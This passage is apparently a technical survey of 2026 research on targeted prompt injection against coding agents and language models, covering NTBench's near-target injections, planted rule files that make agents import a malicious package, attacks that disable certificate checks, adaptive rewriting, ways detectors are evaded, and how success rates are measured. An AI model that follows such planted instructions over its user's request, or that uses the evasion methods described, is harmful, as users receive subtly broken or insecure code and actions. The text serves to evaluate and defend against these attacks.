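Other tests of coding agents also give mixed results. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), attacks planted in repositories worked best on Codex with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and worst on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the combination that also resisted PackHallu best. All four combinations of agent and model were most vulnerable, and warned the user least often, when the user asked them to run tests. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a wide range of models, some several years old, and found that 19.6% of attacked agent runs ended in compromise. In 2026 demonstrations, the AI Now Institute and 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, also got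 coding agents to run hostile programs.

Real attacks seem cruder than those in the laboratory. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026) describes 43 injections found on GitHub and replayed once each on five models with simulated tools. Four models never complied, while a small, fast one did in about a fifth of cases. The attacks succeeded mostly against agents that sort incoming bug reports, especially when the planted text forged the verdict the agent was supposed to reach. A forged verdict closely resembles the agent's normal output, so even among these crude attacks, those close to the task worked best.

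### NTBench: starting from the correct answer

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, built NTBench to compare generic and near-target injection. They suspected that a model could do well on existing tests by rejecting instructions that obviously abandon the user's task, while still accepting small changes that make the answer wrong. In their example, a user asks for a public workshop announcement based on planning notes. A generic injection in the notes asks the model to print one unrelated word. A near-target injection asks it to give the workshop time as 11 a.m. instead of 10 a.m., which would still produce an announcement but make people arrive an hour late.

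Let $y_{\text{ref}}$ be a correct outcome, $d$ a measure of how much two outcomes differ, and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of outcomes that are incorrect or harmful for the task. The near-targets are

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{near}} = \{\,y : d(y, y_{\text{ref}}) \le \epsilon\,\} \cap \mathcal{D},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how far from the correct outcome a target may be. A paraphrase lies close to the correct answer but outside $\mathcal{D}$, so it isn't a target.

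Gong and colleagues never calculate $d$. They build the attacks as follows:

1. They obtain a correct outcome. For language tasks, a model answers the question with no injection present. For agent tasks, they take the next step from the benchmark's own solution.
2. A language model, the generator, proposes small changes to that outcome, together with instructions that ask for them.
3. Automatic checks remove changes that leave the outcome acceptable. For agent tasks, they also remove actions that the agent's tools couldn't perform.
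4. The researchers insert each remaining instruction into the material that the tested model reads, leaving everything else unchanged.

The test of whether the targets really were close compared the likelihood a model assigned to each target with the likelihood it assigned to the correct answer, given only the clean task. The typical gap was 53–74% smaller for incorrect targets, and 45–61% smaller for harmful ones, than for the fixed, unrelated targets used as a baseline. A target that the model already finds fairly likely should be easier to induce by injection.

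The benchmark has two tracks. In the incorrect track, the target is simply wrong. In the harmful track, somebody who relies on the result would lose money, data, privacy or security, even if the rest of the answer is correct. One banking task is to schedule a recurring payment of 50.0. The incorrect target schedules it a day late, and the harmful one raises it to 51.0. The distinction is slight in this example, and Gong and colleagues accept that a target can qualify for both tracks.

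Three experts checked 600 of the targets. On language tasks, they confirmed by majority vote 91.3% of the targets labeled incorrect and 86.7% of those labeled harmful. On agent tasks, they confirmed 98.0% and 92.0%.

An attack counts as successful only if the model makes the specified error under attack and doesn't make it in a clean run, without the attack. The clean run is needed because a model can make the same error without being attacked, as Code Llama did in CodePoisonRAG. One clean run can still miss an error that a model makes only occasionally, and two of the models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, didn't run at the setting that minimizes random variation. But a chance error would count only if it matched the attacker's target, so chance is unlikely to explain large differences.

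### Low rates for fixed targets, higher rates for near-targets

Gong and colleagues tested seven models on 1,399 language tasks from ten datasets and on agent tasks from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. Every model received the same texts. Each kind of attack had three attempts per task, and the table shows how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Model | AgentDojo, fixed | AgentDojo, incorrect | AgentDojo, harmful | Language, fixed | Language, incorrect | Language, harmful |
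|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |
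| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |

Injections with near-targets succeeded more often than those with fixed targets on every model. On AgentDojo, the success rate for incorrect targets was five times the baseline for Opus 5 and 14 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 3.2% to 36.7% on language tasks. On those tasks, one attempt at an incorrect target succeeded more often than three attempts at fixed ones on every model, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the gap.

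A low rate for generic injection doesn't imply a low rate for near-target injection, but it may still indicate which models are safer. On language tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the highest for both fixed and incorrect targets. Opus 5 is the main exception, ranking fifth of seven on fixed targets and second on incorrect ones.

The fixed-target rates on AgentDojo are too low to support a ranking. The percentages are consistent with about 130 tasks per model, so the difference between 2.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.5% for Opus 5 would be three successes versus two. The gap was much larger on Gray Swan's benchmark, with 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts, and the models ranked in the same order on NTBench's incorrect targets. A harder generic test may predict the order better than an easy one, but two models are weak evidence.

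The models also ran with different reasoning settings: off for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and low for Opus 5, Gemini, GLM and Kimi. This could explain some of the gap between Sol and Opus 5, but it can't explain why Sol did so much worse against near-targets, since its settings stayed the same.

### More than the target changes

Gong and colleagues chose the baseline texts for language tasks at random from a stock of 1,700. The generator wrote each near-target text for one particular task, and was given the user's request, the surrounding document and the correct answer. For agent tasks it was also given descriptions of the tools and the relevant starting data, and it had to phrase the injection as a correction to the user's request. Gong and colleagues used another prompt to rewrite instructions in the style of the surrounding content, but they don't say whether they did this for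 the baseline texts. The near-target texts may have succeeded partly because they were better tailored to their tasks.

The tests for success also differ. On agent tasks, a near-target attack usually counts as successful once the agent calls the right tool with the right key values. A fixed-target attack counts only if the agent's environment reaches the state the attacker wanted, which can be harder to achieve.

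Hofer and colleagues' results help separate the effect of the target from that of the wording. In one version of their attack, GPT-5 wrote and revised texts for a single known task, but the attacker's goal was still unrelated to that task. These texts succeeded 4.5% of the time on GPT-5. On the same benchmark, NTBench's single, unrevised attempts at incorrect targets succeeded 13.7% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower rate for Hofer and colleagues' attack suggests that tailored wording is not enough, but the two studies used different models and selections of tasks, and GPT-5 used more reasoning. A cleaner test would have the same generator write equally tailored texts for both kinds of target.

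The choice of goal is a bigger problem for targeted injection. In NTBench, the generator can pick any three different errors that suit the task. An attacker who wants ECB mode, or an import of one particular package, has to make that outcome fit whatever the programmer requests. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't show near-target attacks to be better at reaching a goal fixed in advance.

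An attacker who publishes a library comment or a web answer also can't see the victim's request or the correct response to it. CodePoisonRAG rarely worked on requests the attacker hadn't anticipated. NTBench avoids this difficulty because it places the injected text directly in the material for each language task, and on agent tasks it excludes places the agent wouldn't have read.

In other respects NTBench is an easy test. Each injection is one plain instruction, and nobody revised it after seeing how a model responded. On language tasks, a system message warned most of the models that the retrieved material was untrusted. INSEC and PackHallu gained a lot from repeated search, so an attacker could probably improve NTBench's injections the same way.

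### Near-target injection in code

In LCC, one of the ten language datasets, the model reads part of a code file and writes the next line. In the example Gong and colleagues give, the file configures network equipment and has a setting that makes the program check security certificates. The baseline attack is an instruction to write a comment advertising a product. The incorrect target stores some values in a variable, and the harmful target turns off the certificate check by default.

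| Model | Fixed | Incorrect | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 15.2% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.0% | 25.3% | 11.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.0% | 38.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 56.6% | 49.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 66.7% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 42.4% | 80.8% | 74.7% |

The percentages are consistent with 99 tasks, so GPT-5.6 Sol wrote none of the baseline targets, 56 of the incorrect ones and 49 of the harmful ones. For six of the seven models, harmful targets succeeded more often on LCC than on any other language dataset, though for Opus 5 the margin was tiny. A likely reason is that code gives the model less to check the injection against. A document about the adrenal gland contains the fact that contradicts a false answer, but a setting in a program can usually be changed without any visible contradiction, as was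 the case with the cipher mode in the encryption helper.

This is the most direct evidence from current models that resistance to off-task injection doesn't carry over to code. But it covers only a narrow kind of programming, in which the models wrote one line at a time, and nobody ran the code. A language model judged only whether the output carried out the injected instruction, so an attack could count as a success even if the rest of the program didn't work. In the printed example, the harmful line replaces the one the file needs next. A later completion might supply the missing line, but the test doesn't check this.

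The incorrect track also matches targeted injection only loosely, because an incorrect next line may cause an error that the programmer sees immediately. The harmful track is a closer match, but its definition of harm covers much more than software weaknesses. Experts confirmed 86.7% of the harmful targets they checked across all the language datasets, but Gong and colleagues give no separate figure for code.

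AgentDyn includes GitHub tasks, but the printed example involves managing repositories, not writing code. The user wants to star a project that has no stars, and the attacker wants the agent to star a different project or delete the one the user chose. The published rates combine these tasks with shopping and everyday errands. For incorrect targets, the rates rose from 2.1% to 32.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol and from zero to 16.5% on Opus 5. The published rates don't measure how well either model writes code under attack.

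Unlike NTBench, PackHallu had agents write whole programs and fixed the attacker's goal in advance. Wang and colleagues didn't test a generic attack through the same rule files, so the comparison has to come from another study. Sonnet 4.6 withstood all of Saban's multi-step browser attacks, but in Claude Code it often imported PackHallu's package. PackHallu's target was closer to the user's request, but its injected text also arrived in a rule file, so we can't tell from these results which difference mattered more.

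## How success is measured, and why the figures cannot be ranked

PackHallu's 79% is the share of programs with the wrong import. HACKODE's 84% is the share of searches that found a working string, and INSEC's 73–76% on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct is the share of completions in which a code scanner found a weakness. A ranking based on these figures would mostly reflect how each paper defines success.

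### What an attack has to achieve

In the encryption helper, an attacker who wants ECB mode needs several things to go right. The model has to write the ECB argument, and it has to do so in the call that encrypts the customer records, not in some unused example. The function has to work, or the programmer will rewrite it. The mode has to expose something, which it wouldn't if the function only ever encrypted one block of random data. Finally, the deployed program has to reach that call. Researchers check different parts of this chain:

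| Attack or test | What must appear | Where | Must the program work? | What confirms the weakness? | Must the harmful part run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowCode | Code equivalent to the target code | Target position | Valid syntax only | No separate check | No |
| INSEC | Any code with the chosen weakness | Anywhere in the program | No (measured on other tasks) | CodeQL | No |
| XOXO | Any weakness | Anywhere in the program | Yes, it must pass every functional test | A security test | Only in that test |
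| ImportSnare | The chosen package | Import statement | No | Not needed | No |
| PackHallu, syntactic rate | The chosen package | Import statement | No | Not needed | No |
| PackHallu, deployable rate | The chosen package | Import statement | It must run | Not needed | Yes |
| NTBench, code tasks | The injected change | Next line of the file | No | No separate check | No |

Yang and colleagues accept any code that does the same thing as the target code, although their formal definition requires an exact sequence of tokens. They also require valid syntax, but a program with valid syntax can still crash. XOXO has the strictest test of whether the program works, but the loosest test of whether it matches the target. In HACKODE and CodePoisonRAG, an answer counts as a success if it reproduces the planted flaw. Heibel and Lowd reported separately how many programs contained MaPP's flaws and how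 many passed their tests, so their figures don't show how many did both.

The unit of counting also varies. INSEC's rate is a share of completions, with 100 completions per task. NTBench's is the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded, whereas the Gray Swan competition counted every failed draft. The choice of what to count can change a figure greatly. HACKODE's 84% falls to about 49% if one counts successes on new prompts and counts failed searches as failures.

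### What an average hides

Yang and colleagues tested 31 cases. An average over them can't show whether an attack works fairly well on all of them or perfectly on some and never on others, so they added two measures. The not bad cases rate (NBR) is the share of cases with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 20%. The selective threat factor (STF) adds up the ASRs above 80% and divides the sum by the number of all cases, $N$:

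$$\mathrm{NBR} = 1 - \frac{\#\{i : \mathrm{ASR}_i < 20\%\}}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{STF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,\mathrm{ASR}_i > 80\%} \mathrm{ASR}_i .$$

Suppose an attack has four cases, with ASRs of 95%, 85%, 60% and 10%. The mean is 62.5%. One case in four falls below 20%, so the NBR is 0.75. Two cases exceed 80%, so the STF is (0.95 + 0.85) / 4 = 0.45. The 60% case raises the NBR but not the STF. Both cut-offs are arbitrary, and the STF is very sensitive to its cut-off. If the 85% case were 79% instead, the mean would fall only to 61%, but the STF would fall to 0.24.

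For ShadowCode's C and C++ cases, the mean ASR was about 80%, the NBR was 0.77 and the STF was 0.76. Since the STF can't exceed the share of cases above 80%, nearly every case that reached 20% must also have passed 80%, and in most of those the attack must have succeeded almost every time. For the remaining objectives, it failed more than four times in five.

Neither measure subtracts the rate found without an attack. With nothing injected, the Python cases had an NBR of 0.22, so about a fifth of them would have counted as feasible attacks anyway. Two pairs of published figures are also inconsistent with the definitions. The STF counts cases above 80% and the NBR counts cases above 20%, so the STF can never be higher than the NBR. But for Java without an attack, the paper gives an STF of 0.03 and an NBR of 0.01. For a short handwritten injection that Yang and colleagues tested for comparison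 on C and C++, it gives an STF of 0.09 and an NBR of 0.08.

### Why PackHallu's stricter rate is sometimes higher

Wang and colleagues distinguish between writing the malicious import and running it. Let $\mathcal{T}^{*}$ be the tasks on which the agent imports the correct package when nobody has tampered with the rule file. Let $\mathcal{T}^{**}$ be the tasks in $\mathcal{T}^{*}$ on which that untampered program also runs. If $Y(q)$ is the code the agent writes for task $q$ under attack, the syntactic and deployable attack success rates are

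$$\mathrm{SASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}^{*}|}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{T}^{*}} \mathbf{1}\big[Y(q)\text{ imports the malicious package}\big],$$

$$\mathrm{DASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}^{**}|}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{T}^{**}} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{running } Y(q) \text{ triggers the malicious behaviour}\big].$$

Although a program has to do more to count towards the DASR, the DASR can be higher than the SASR because it leaves out tasks on which the agent's program fails even without an attack. For the Combined Attack on matplotlib with Gemma4-31B, the DASR is 32.98% and the SASR 32.29%, which fit 31 of 94 tasks and 31 of 96. The agent's program apparently failed without an attack on the two tasks left out. All 31 programs with the malicious import ran, so both rates count the same 31 successes.

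The exclusions matter much more with a weak model. PackHallu's SASR for pandas on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was 70.49%, which fits 43 of 61 tasks, and its DASR was 36.84%, which fits 14 of 38. Dividing the 14 successes by all 61 tasks gives 23%, although some of the 23 excluded tasks might have added successes. The DASR covers only tasks the model can handle, but an attacker would also meet users whose tasks the model can't handle. For seaborn, the same model's DASR seems to be based on nine tasks.

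The DASR can also understate the danger. It requires the program to run, but a real malicious package could act during installation, even if the program later crashed.

The success rate also depends on when success is checked. On Claude Code, PackHallu succeeded in 31% of the numpy tasks, although the agent had initially accepted the substitution in 69%. The 31% figure is right for judging the final code, but the 69% figure better measures whether the model resisted the instruction.

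### The no-attack baseline

A generic injection that asks a model to pay a stranger has a baseline of practically zero, because models don't do this by accident. But they often write vulnerable code without being attacked. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate secure code generation, cites work in which models wrote vulnerable code in 33–45% of generation tasks, and in up to 70% for some programming languages. If an attack study reported 40% vulnerable programs and no baseline, the attack might have had no effect.

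*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on long documents, with and without planted text. Under the simplest attack, the share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's email summaries that included the attacker's link rose from 0% to 21%, and the share of code changes it approved rose from 13% to 34%. Both rises were 21 percentage points, although the code-review attack looks clearly stronger if only the rates under attack are compared.

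A raw success rate can make a counterproductive attack look weakly successful. CodeGeeX2-6b, one of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested, wrote the target code in 11.2% of completions on average with their handwritten injection, but in 15.0% with no injection.

The baseline has to be measured on the same tasks as the attack. CodeGeeX2-6b's no-attack rate ranged from 0.1% on one set of C and C++ exercises to 24.0% on a set of Java ones, so a baseline taken from other tasks could be badly wrong.

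Even with a matched baseline, there is more than one way to express the effect. Let $p_0$ be the rate without the attack and $p_1$ the rate with it. The rise is $p_1 - p_0$, which can't exceed $1 - p_0$. One can also ask what share of the otherwise clean outputs the attack changed:

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}.$$

In CodePoisonRAG, Code Llama produced flawed code in 79 of 85 cases under attack and 25 without it. This gives a raw rate of 93%, a rise of 64 points, and a changed share of 90%, which is the proportion of the 60 originally unflawed cases that became flawed under attack. The changed share assumes that the attack never removes a flaw the model would have written anyway. All three figures are correct, but they measure slightly different things, and a reader needs both underlying rates to calculate them all.

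PackHallu and NTBench filter their results with a clean run, which doesn't fully remove errors that occur at random. If a model makes the target error in 10% of clean runs on every task, an attack with no effect would still score about 10% on the tasks left after filtering with one clean run.

Small samples add further uncertainty. Liu and colleagues calculate that with 100 documents, a 95% confidence interval can extend almost ten points either side of the measured rate, and they don't draw conclusions from small differences. By the same method, XOXO's apparent six successes in twelve programs on GPT 4.1 are compatible with a true rate of 25% to 75%. Its four in ten on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 are compatible with 17% to 69%, so these results can't show which model is safer.

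### Repeated and adaptive attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n .$$

An attack that works 2% of the time would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, and an 87% chance in 100. The same attack on the same model can therefore have a reported success rate of 2% or 87%, depending on how many attempts are allowed.

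In practice, attempts are seldom independent, partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. The average success rate is 10%, from which the formula predicts a success within ten attempts on 65% of tasks. The real figure would be 45%, because repeated attempts don't help on the immune half. The Decoder's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 fit this pattern. Single attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time, from which the formula predicts 99% within 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%.

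The formula's prediction can also be too low, because an attacker may learn from each failure. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) measured this on web agents. Most of its injections came from live web pages that a deployed browser agent had read over the previous year. For each of 1,024 tasks, the tested agent first saw a page with the original injection. If the attack failed, one model examined the agent's run to find out why, and a second rewrote the injection. The second model could change the injection's wording, formatting or position on the page, but not the user's task. A fixed check decided whether the agent had met the attacker's goal, and the search stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts.

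On GPT-5.5, the original injections succeeded on five tasks (0.49%). Adaptation raised this to 668 tasks (65.23%). Sixty-four independent attempts per task, each with a 0.49% chance of success, would have succeeded on only about 27% of tasks.

The 65% is the share of tasks on which at least one of up to 64 adapted texts worked, not the chance that a given text works. The attacker wrote each text for one particular task, page and agent. Somebody who publishes a rule file or a library comment can't tailor it in this way.

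Chen and colleagues also report intermediate results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without a detector that screens each page before the agent reads it. The table compares them with the formula's prediction from the first attempt.

| Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| 8 | 27.9% | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| 64 | 92.7% | 93.55% | 84.18% |

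The prediction closely matches the result at 64 attempts, but only by coincidence. Most of the successes came within the first eight attempts, and the remaining tasks were harder. The detector's measured effect also depends on the number of attempts. The detector cut the success rate by about two-thirds when the attacker only replayed the original text, but by a tenth when the attacker had 64 attempts.

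Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 81.43% of tasks where the attacker only wanted a different answer, and on 28.52% where the agent had to change something in an application. Writing a weak cipher mode is arguably closer to giving a wrong answer than to taking an unauthorised action, which is a reason to worry about generated code, but the experiment didn't test code generation.

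### What counts as stealth

Yang and colleagues measure stealth by the number of injected tokens and characters because they expect that only a person would find the text. ShadowCode achieved an attack success rate above 80% with only eight tokens. But length is a poor measure of whether a person would notice the text. Yang and colleagues prefer illegible text, while Wang and colleagues prefer text that makes sense, and neither group tested its choice on human readers.

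Another measure of success is how often automatic detectors miss the injected text. Wang and colleagues ran five detectors on 100 clean rule files and 100 doctored ones. PromptArmor missed 20 of the doctored files but also flagged 34 of the clean ones. ProtectAI-DeBERTa missed every doctored file and flagged three clean ones. A miss rate should be read alongside the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flagged every file would miss nothing.

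A model may follow an injection even if it can recognize it as an attack. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in the classification test. Detection scores and attack success rates are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

For targeted injection, whether the result looks normal matters at least as much. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ran behind the detector, 194 attacks changed something in an application, and in 182 of them the agent also completed the user's task. A user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed nearly all of them. The equivalent for code is a vulnerable program that passes its functional tests.

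### Scanners and models as referees

Static analysers such as CodeQL examine a program without running it, looking for known patterns and tracing where untrusted input can end up. Tessa and colleagues describe a vulnerable program that CodeQL missed. The program decodes a token from a web request and loads it as a serialised object, which lets whoever sent the request run code of their choice. CodeQL reported no vulnerability because it lost track of the data inside an error-handling block. Another analyser, Bandit, flagged the program, and so did GPT-4o.

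The analysers disagree on more than odd cases. Tessa and colleagues cite a comparison in which Bandit and a third analyser, Bearer, gave security scores 25% lower than CodeQL's. They also point out that the standard evaluations of methods for safer code use different analysers, tasks and weaknesses, so an 80% security rate for one method isn't comparable with 80% for another. Attack success rates aren't comparable either, because the rate on identical programs could rise or fall with the choice of analyser.

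A scanner also can't determine whether the program works. Tessa and colleagues cite SVEN, a hardening method whose outputs counted as secure 71.91% of the time, but as both secure and functional only 29.14% of the time. A method can look safe by producing code that does too little to contain a weakness. Counting broken programs as successes can also inflate an attack's success rate, as with INSEC.

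Some of a referee's errors cancel out when one subtracts the baseline, but not all of them. Suppose it recognises a share $s$ of the vulnerable programs and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the sound ones. If the true vulnerability rate goes from $t_0$ to $t_1$, the measured rise is

$$(s - f)\,(t_1 - t_0).$$

With $s$ at 80% and $f$ at 20%, a true increase from 10% to 60% would be measured as an increase from 26% to 56%. The false alarms inflate the baseline, and the errors together shrink the measured rise from 50 points to 30.

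This calculation holds only if the judge makes mistakes equally often with and without the attack. A language model used as the judge may err at a different rate under attack, because the planted text can influence it too. In LongPIBench, a message posing as one from a senior engineer raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's approval of code changes from 13% to 87%. That is a small model, and a stronger one might resist, but a judge that reads CodePoisonRAG's code together with the comment claiming it is safe could be influenced in the same way. Researchers can reduce this risk by removing comments before the model judges the code.

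The judge's instructions can also change the result. Chen and colleagues' instructions for judging completed tasks contain both a strict test and a loose one, and the same run can fail the first and pass the second. The strict test requires the agent to achieve the attacker's whole goal, while the loose one counts any step towards it, including an attempted action that had no effect.

### What a comparable report should state

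At a minimum, readers need the following to compare one targeted attack with another:

- **The success test.** The report should define the target and its position, and say whether the program had to pass functional tests, contain a confirmed weakness or run the harmful part.
- **The counts.** Each percentage needs its numerator, denominator and a confidence interval, along with the reason for leaving out any tasks.
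- **The no-attack rate.** This should come from the same model and tasks, with enough clean runs to catch errors that occur only sometimes.
- **The attempts.** Readers need to know how many the attacker made per task, what the attacker learned from each failure, and whether the final text was new for each task or the same throughout.
- **Delivery.** If the researchers put the text straight into the prompt, they should say so. Otherwise, they should report how often it reached the model.
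- **The referee.** The report should name the scanner or model judge and its version, give the instructions for a model judge, and say how often human reviewers agreed with a sample of verdicts from both attacked and clean runs.
- **The system under test.** This includes the exact model, its reasoning setting, the agent framework and any confirmation steps that the researchers switched off.

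## Which defences against ordinary prompt injection carry over

Most defences against prompt injection rely on the planted text reading like an attack, conflicting with the user's request, or pushing the agent towards an action it has no permission to take. A comment that nudges a model towards ECB mode does none of these things. Few researchers have tested defences on targeted injection, so whether several of them carry over must be inferred from how they work.

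### Detectors

A detector examines text before the agent reads it and flags anything that looks like an injection. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 100 clean rule files and 100 doctored ones, and the table gives the full results.

| Detector | How it decides | Doctored files missed | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | A small classifier trained on examples of injections | 100 | 3 |
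| DataSentinel | A model has to repeat a secret key after reading the file, and failure counts as a sign of injection | 49 | 16 |
| PromptGuard | A small classifier from Meta | 46 | 5 |
| PIShield | A classifier reads the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 11 |
| PromptArmor | GPT-5 judges whether the file contains an injection | 20 | 34 |

Wang and colleagues say PromptArmor raises false alarms because even harmless rule files consist of instructions to an agent. This probably also explains many of the misses. DataSentinel, for example, detects an injection only if it distracts the model from repeating the key, and a rule about which package to import is unlikely to do that.

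PIShield has the best balance, but Wang and colleagues consider its false-alarm rate too high for practical use. If one rule file in 1,000 were malicious, only about one PIShield alarm in 140 would be genuine. With so many false alarms, PIShield would be unusable for screening everything an agent reads. But a programmer installs a rule file once, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check, so PIShield could still help decide which files need a closer look.

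A determined attacker would probably evade these detectors more often than the miss rates suggest, because PackHallu's search did not try to evade them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking, including PromptGuard and DataSentinel, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* cites a January 2026 review of 78 studies, which also found that adaptive attacks can bypass many defences. An attacker who wants a particular import could add a detector's verdict to PackHallu's score and run the same search.

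In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents with Prompt Guard 2 as a filter refused 99.6% of harmful requests wrapped in a familiar jailbreak template. The agents refused only 11.1% of plainly worded ones, about the same as with no filter. The classifier apparently reacted to the template rather than the harm, which suggests that small classifiers learn to recognise familiar attack wording. These were requests from the user rather than injections, but a targeted comment also lacks the familiar wording, so the filter may miss it too.

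Detectors built on language models can become targets themselves. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts, found in March, with instructions hidden in the code that were meant to manipulate the company's detection systems.

### Finding injected text in code

Yang and colleagues checked whether a model's internal representations could reveal ShadowCode's injected text. For each of 1,640 code segments, they extracted a vector from a late layer of CodeGemma-2b, then plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The vectors for clean and injected code overlapped almost completely. Yang and colleagues conclude that detection by meaning may be difficult, but a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence, because reducing a long vector to two numbers can hide a small, consistent difference that a trained classifier would detect.

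*CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had more success by examining small pieces of code separately. The tool parses a file and picks out comments, text strings, names and any prominent code that has little connection to the rest of the program. It then applies up to three checks to each piece, stopping as soon as one flags it.

The cheapest check looks for phrases that cancel earlier instructions, invisible characters and unusual amounts of punctuation. The next measures how surprising each token $z_i$ is to a small local model $q$:

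$$r_i = -\log q(z_i \mid \text{everything before } z_i).$$

A short planted string barely changes the average surprise of the tokens in a whole file. CodeSentinel therefore averages only the most surprising tokens within one comment or name, and compares the result with that of clean pieces of the same type. This works best on the strange strings that ShadowCode and INSEC produce.

The last check is meant for planted text that looks natural. The tool replaces a piece $n$ with something neutral and measures how much the local model's prediction changes:

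$$s(n) = \mathrm{JSD}\big(\pi(X),\, \pi(X^{(n)})\big).$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $X^{(n)}$ is the prompt with the piece neutralised, and $\pi$ is the next-token distribution. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. CodeSentinel removes or replaces whatever the checks flag, but only in the copy sent to the coding model.

Cheng and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.80 across six attacks, including 0.90 for INSEC, 0.85 for ShadowCode and 0.80 for XOXO. F1 combines the share of planted pieces found with the share of alarms that were correct. If both shares were 0.8, the tool would miss one planted piece in five, and one alarm in five would be false.

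CodeSentinel cut the attack success rate from 18.3% to 5.8% on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, from 27.1% to 7.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and from 24.1% to 8.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These are good results for a defence that needs no access to the coding model's weights. However, Cheng and colleagues don't break the rates down by attack, and two of the six attacks target models that audit code rather than write it. They also give no rate for clean code, so some of the remaining attacks counted as successes may reflect errors the models would have made anyway.

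Natural-looking attacks were harder to catch. When Cheng and colleagues set the alarm thresholds without any XOXO examples, the score for XOXO fell from 0.80 to 0.67, while the scores for INSEC and ShadowCode didn't change. The last check has two likely weaknesses against targeted injection. First, a legitimate comment such as "use recursion" also changes what a model writes next, so this influence alone doesn't show that a comment is malicious. Second, the check looks only at the next token after the cursor, but an attacker's target position may be many lines later.

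Cheng and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knows how the tool works. The detection score fell from 0.82 to 0.62 when the attacker planted several copies of the same text, so that neutralising any one of them changed little. It fell from 0.82 to 0.66 when the attacker instead rewrote the surrounding code to make the text less surprising, and to 0.74 when the attacker added 20 harmless decoys.

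Cheng and colleagues call this score F1 in one place and AUROC in another. It is probably AUROC, since 0.82 matches the AUROC they report for the tool elsewhere. AUROC is the chance that a planted piece scores higher than a clean one, and guessing gives 0.5. A fall from 0.82 to 0.62 would therefore remove more than 60% of the tool's advantage over guessing, a bigger loss than the paper suggests. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how often these adapted attacks changed the generated code.

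### Removing the comments

If nobody can reliably tell which comments are malicious, a defender could delete every comment. Yang and colleagues first tested partial deletion, removing ShadowCode's characters 5% at a time. The attack still worked well with half of its characters gone, and its success rate fell to the no-attack baseline only as the rest were removed. A defender who doesn't know where the planted text is would have to delete the same share of every comment in the project.

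Complete deletion stops attacks that depend on comments, but an attacker can put the text elsewhere. Yang and colleagues moved it into a value assigned to a variable, and into a message that the program prints:

| Where the text was | C/C++ | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable assignment | 67.5% | 90.1% | 78.6% |
| Printed message | 65.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |

These success rates are only 6 to 15 percentage points lower than with comments. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but later attacks also work without comments. XOXO changes only names, and CodePoisonRAG, which puts the flaw in the example code itself, worked almost as well without its comments.

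Removing comments may still be worthwhile against some optimised strings, because HACKODE's strings worked far less often on Mistral as variable names than as comments. But a filter that cleans the project's files would miss INSEC's comment, which the plug-in adds later, as the request leaves the editor.

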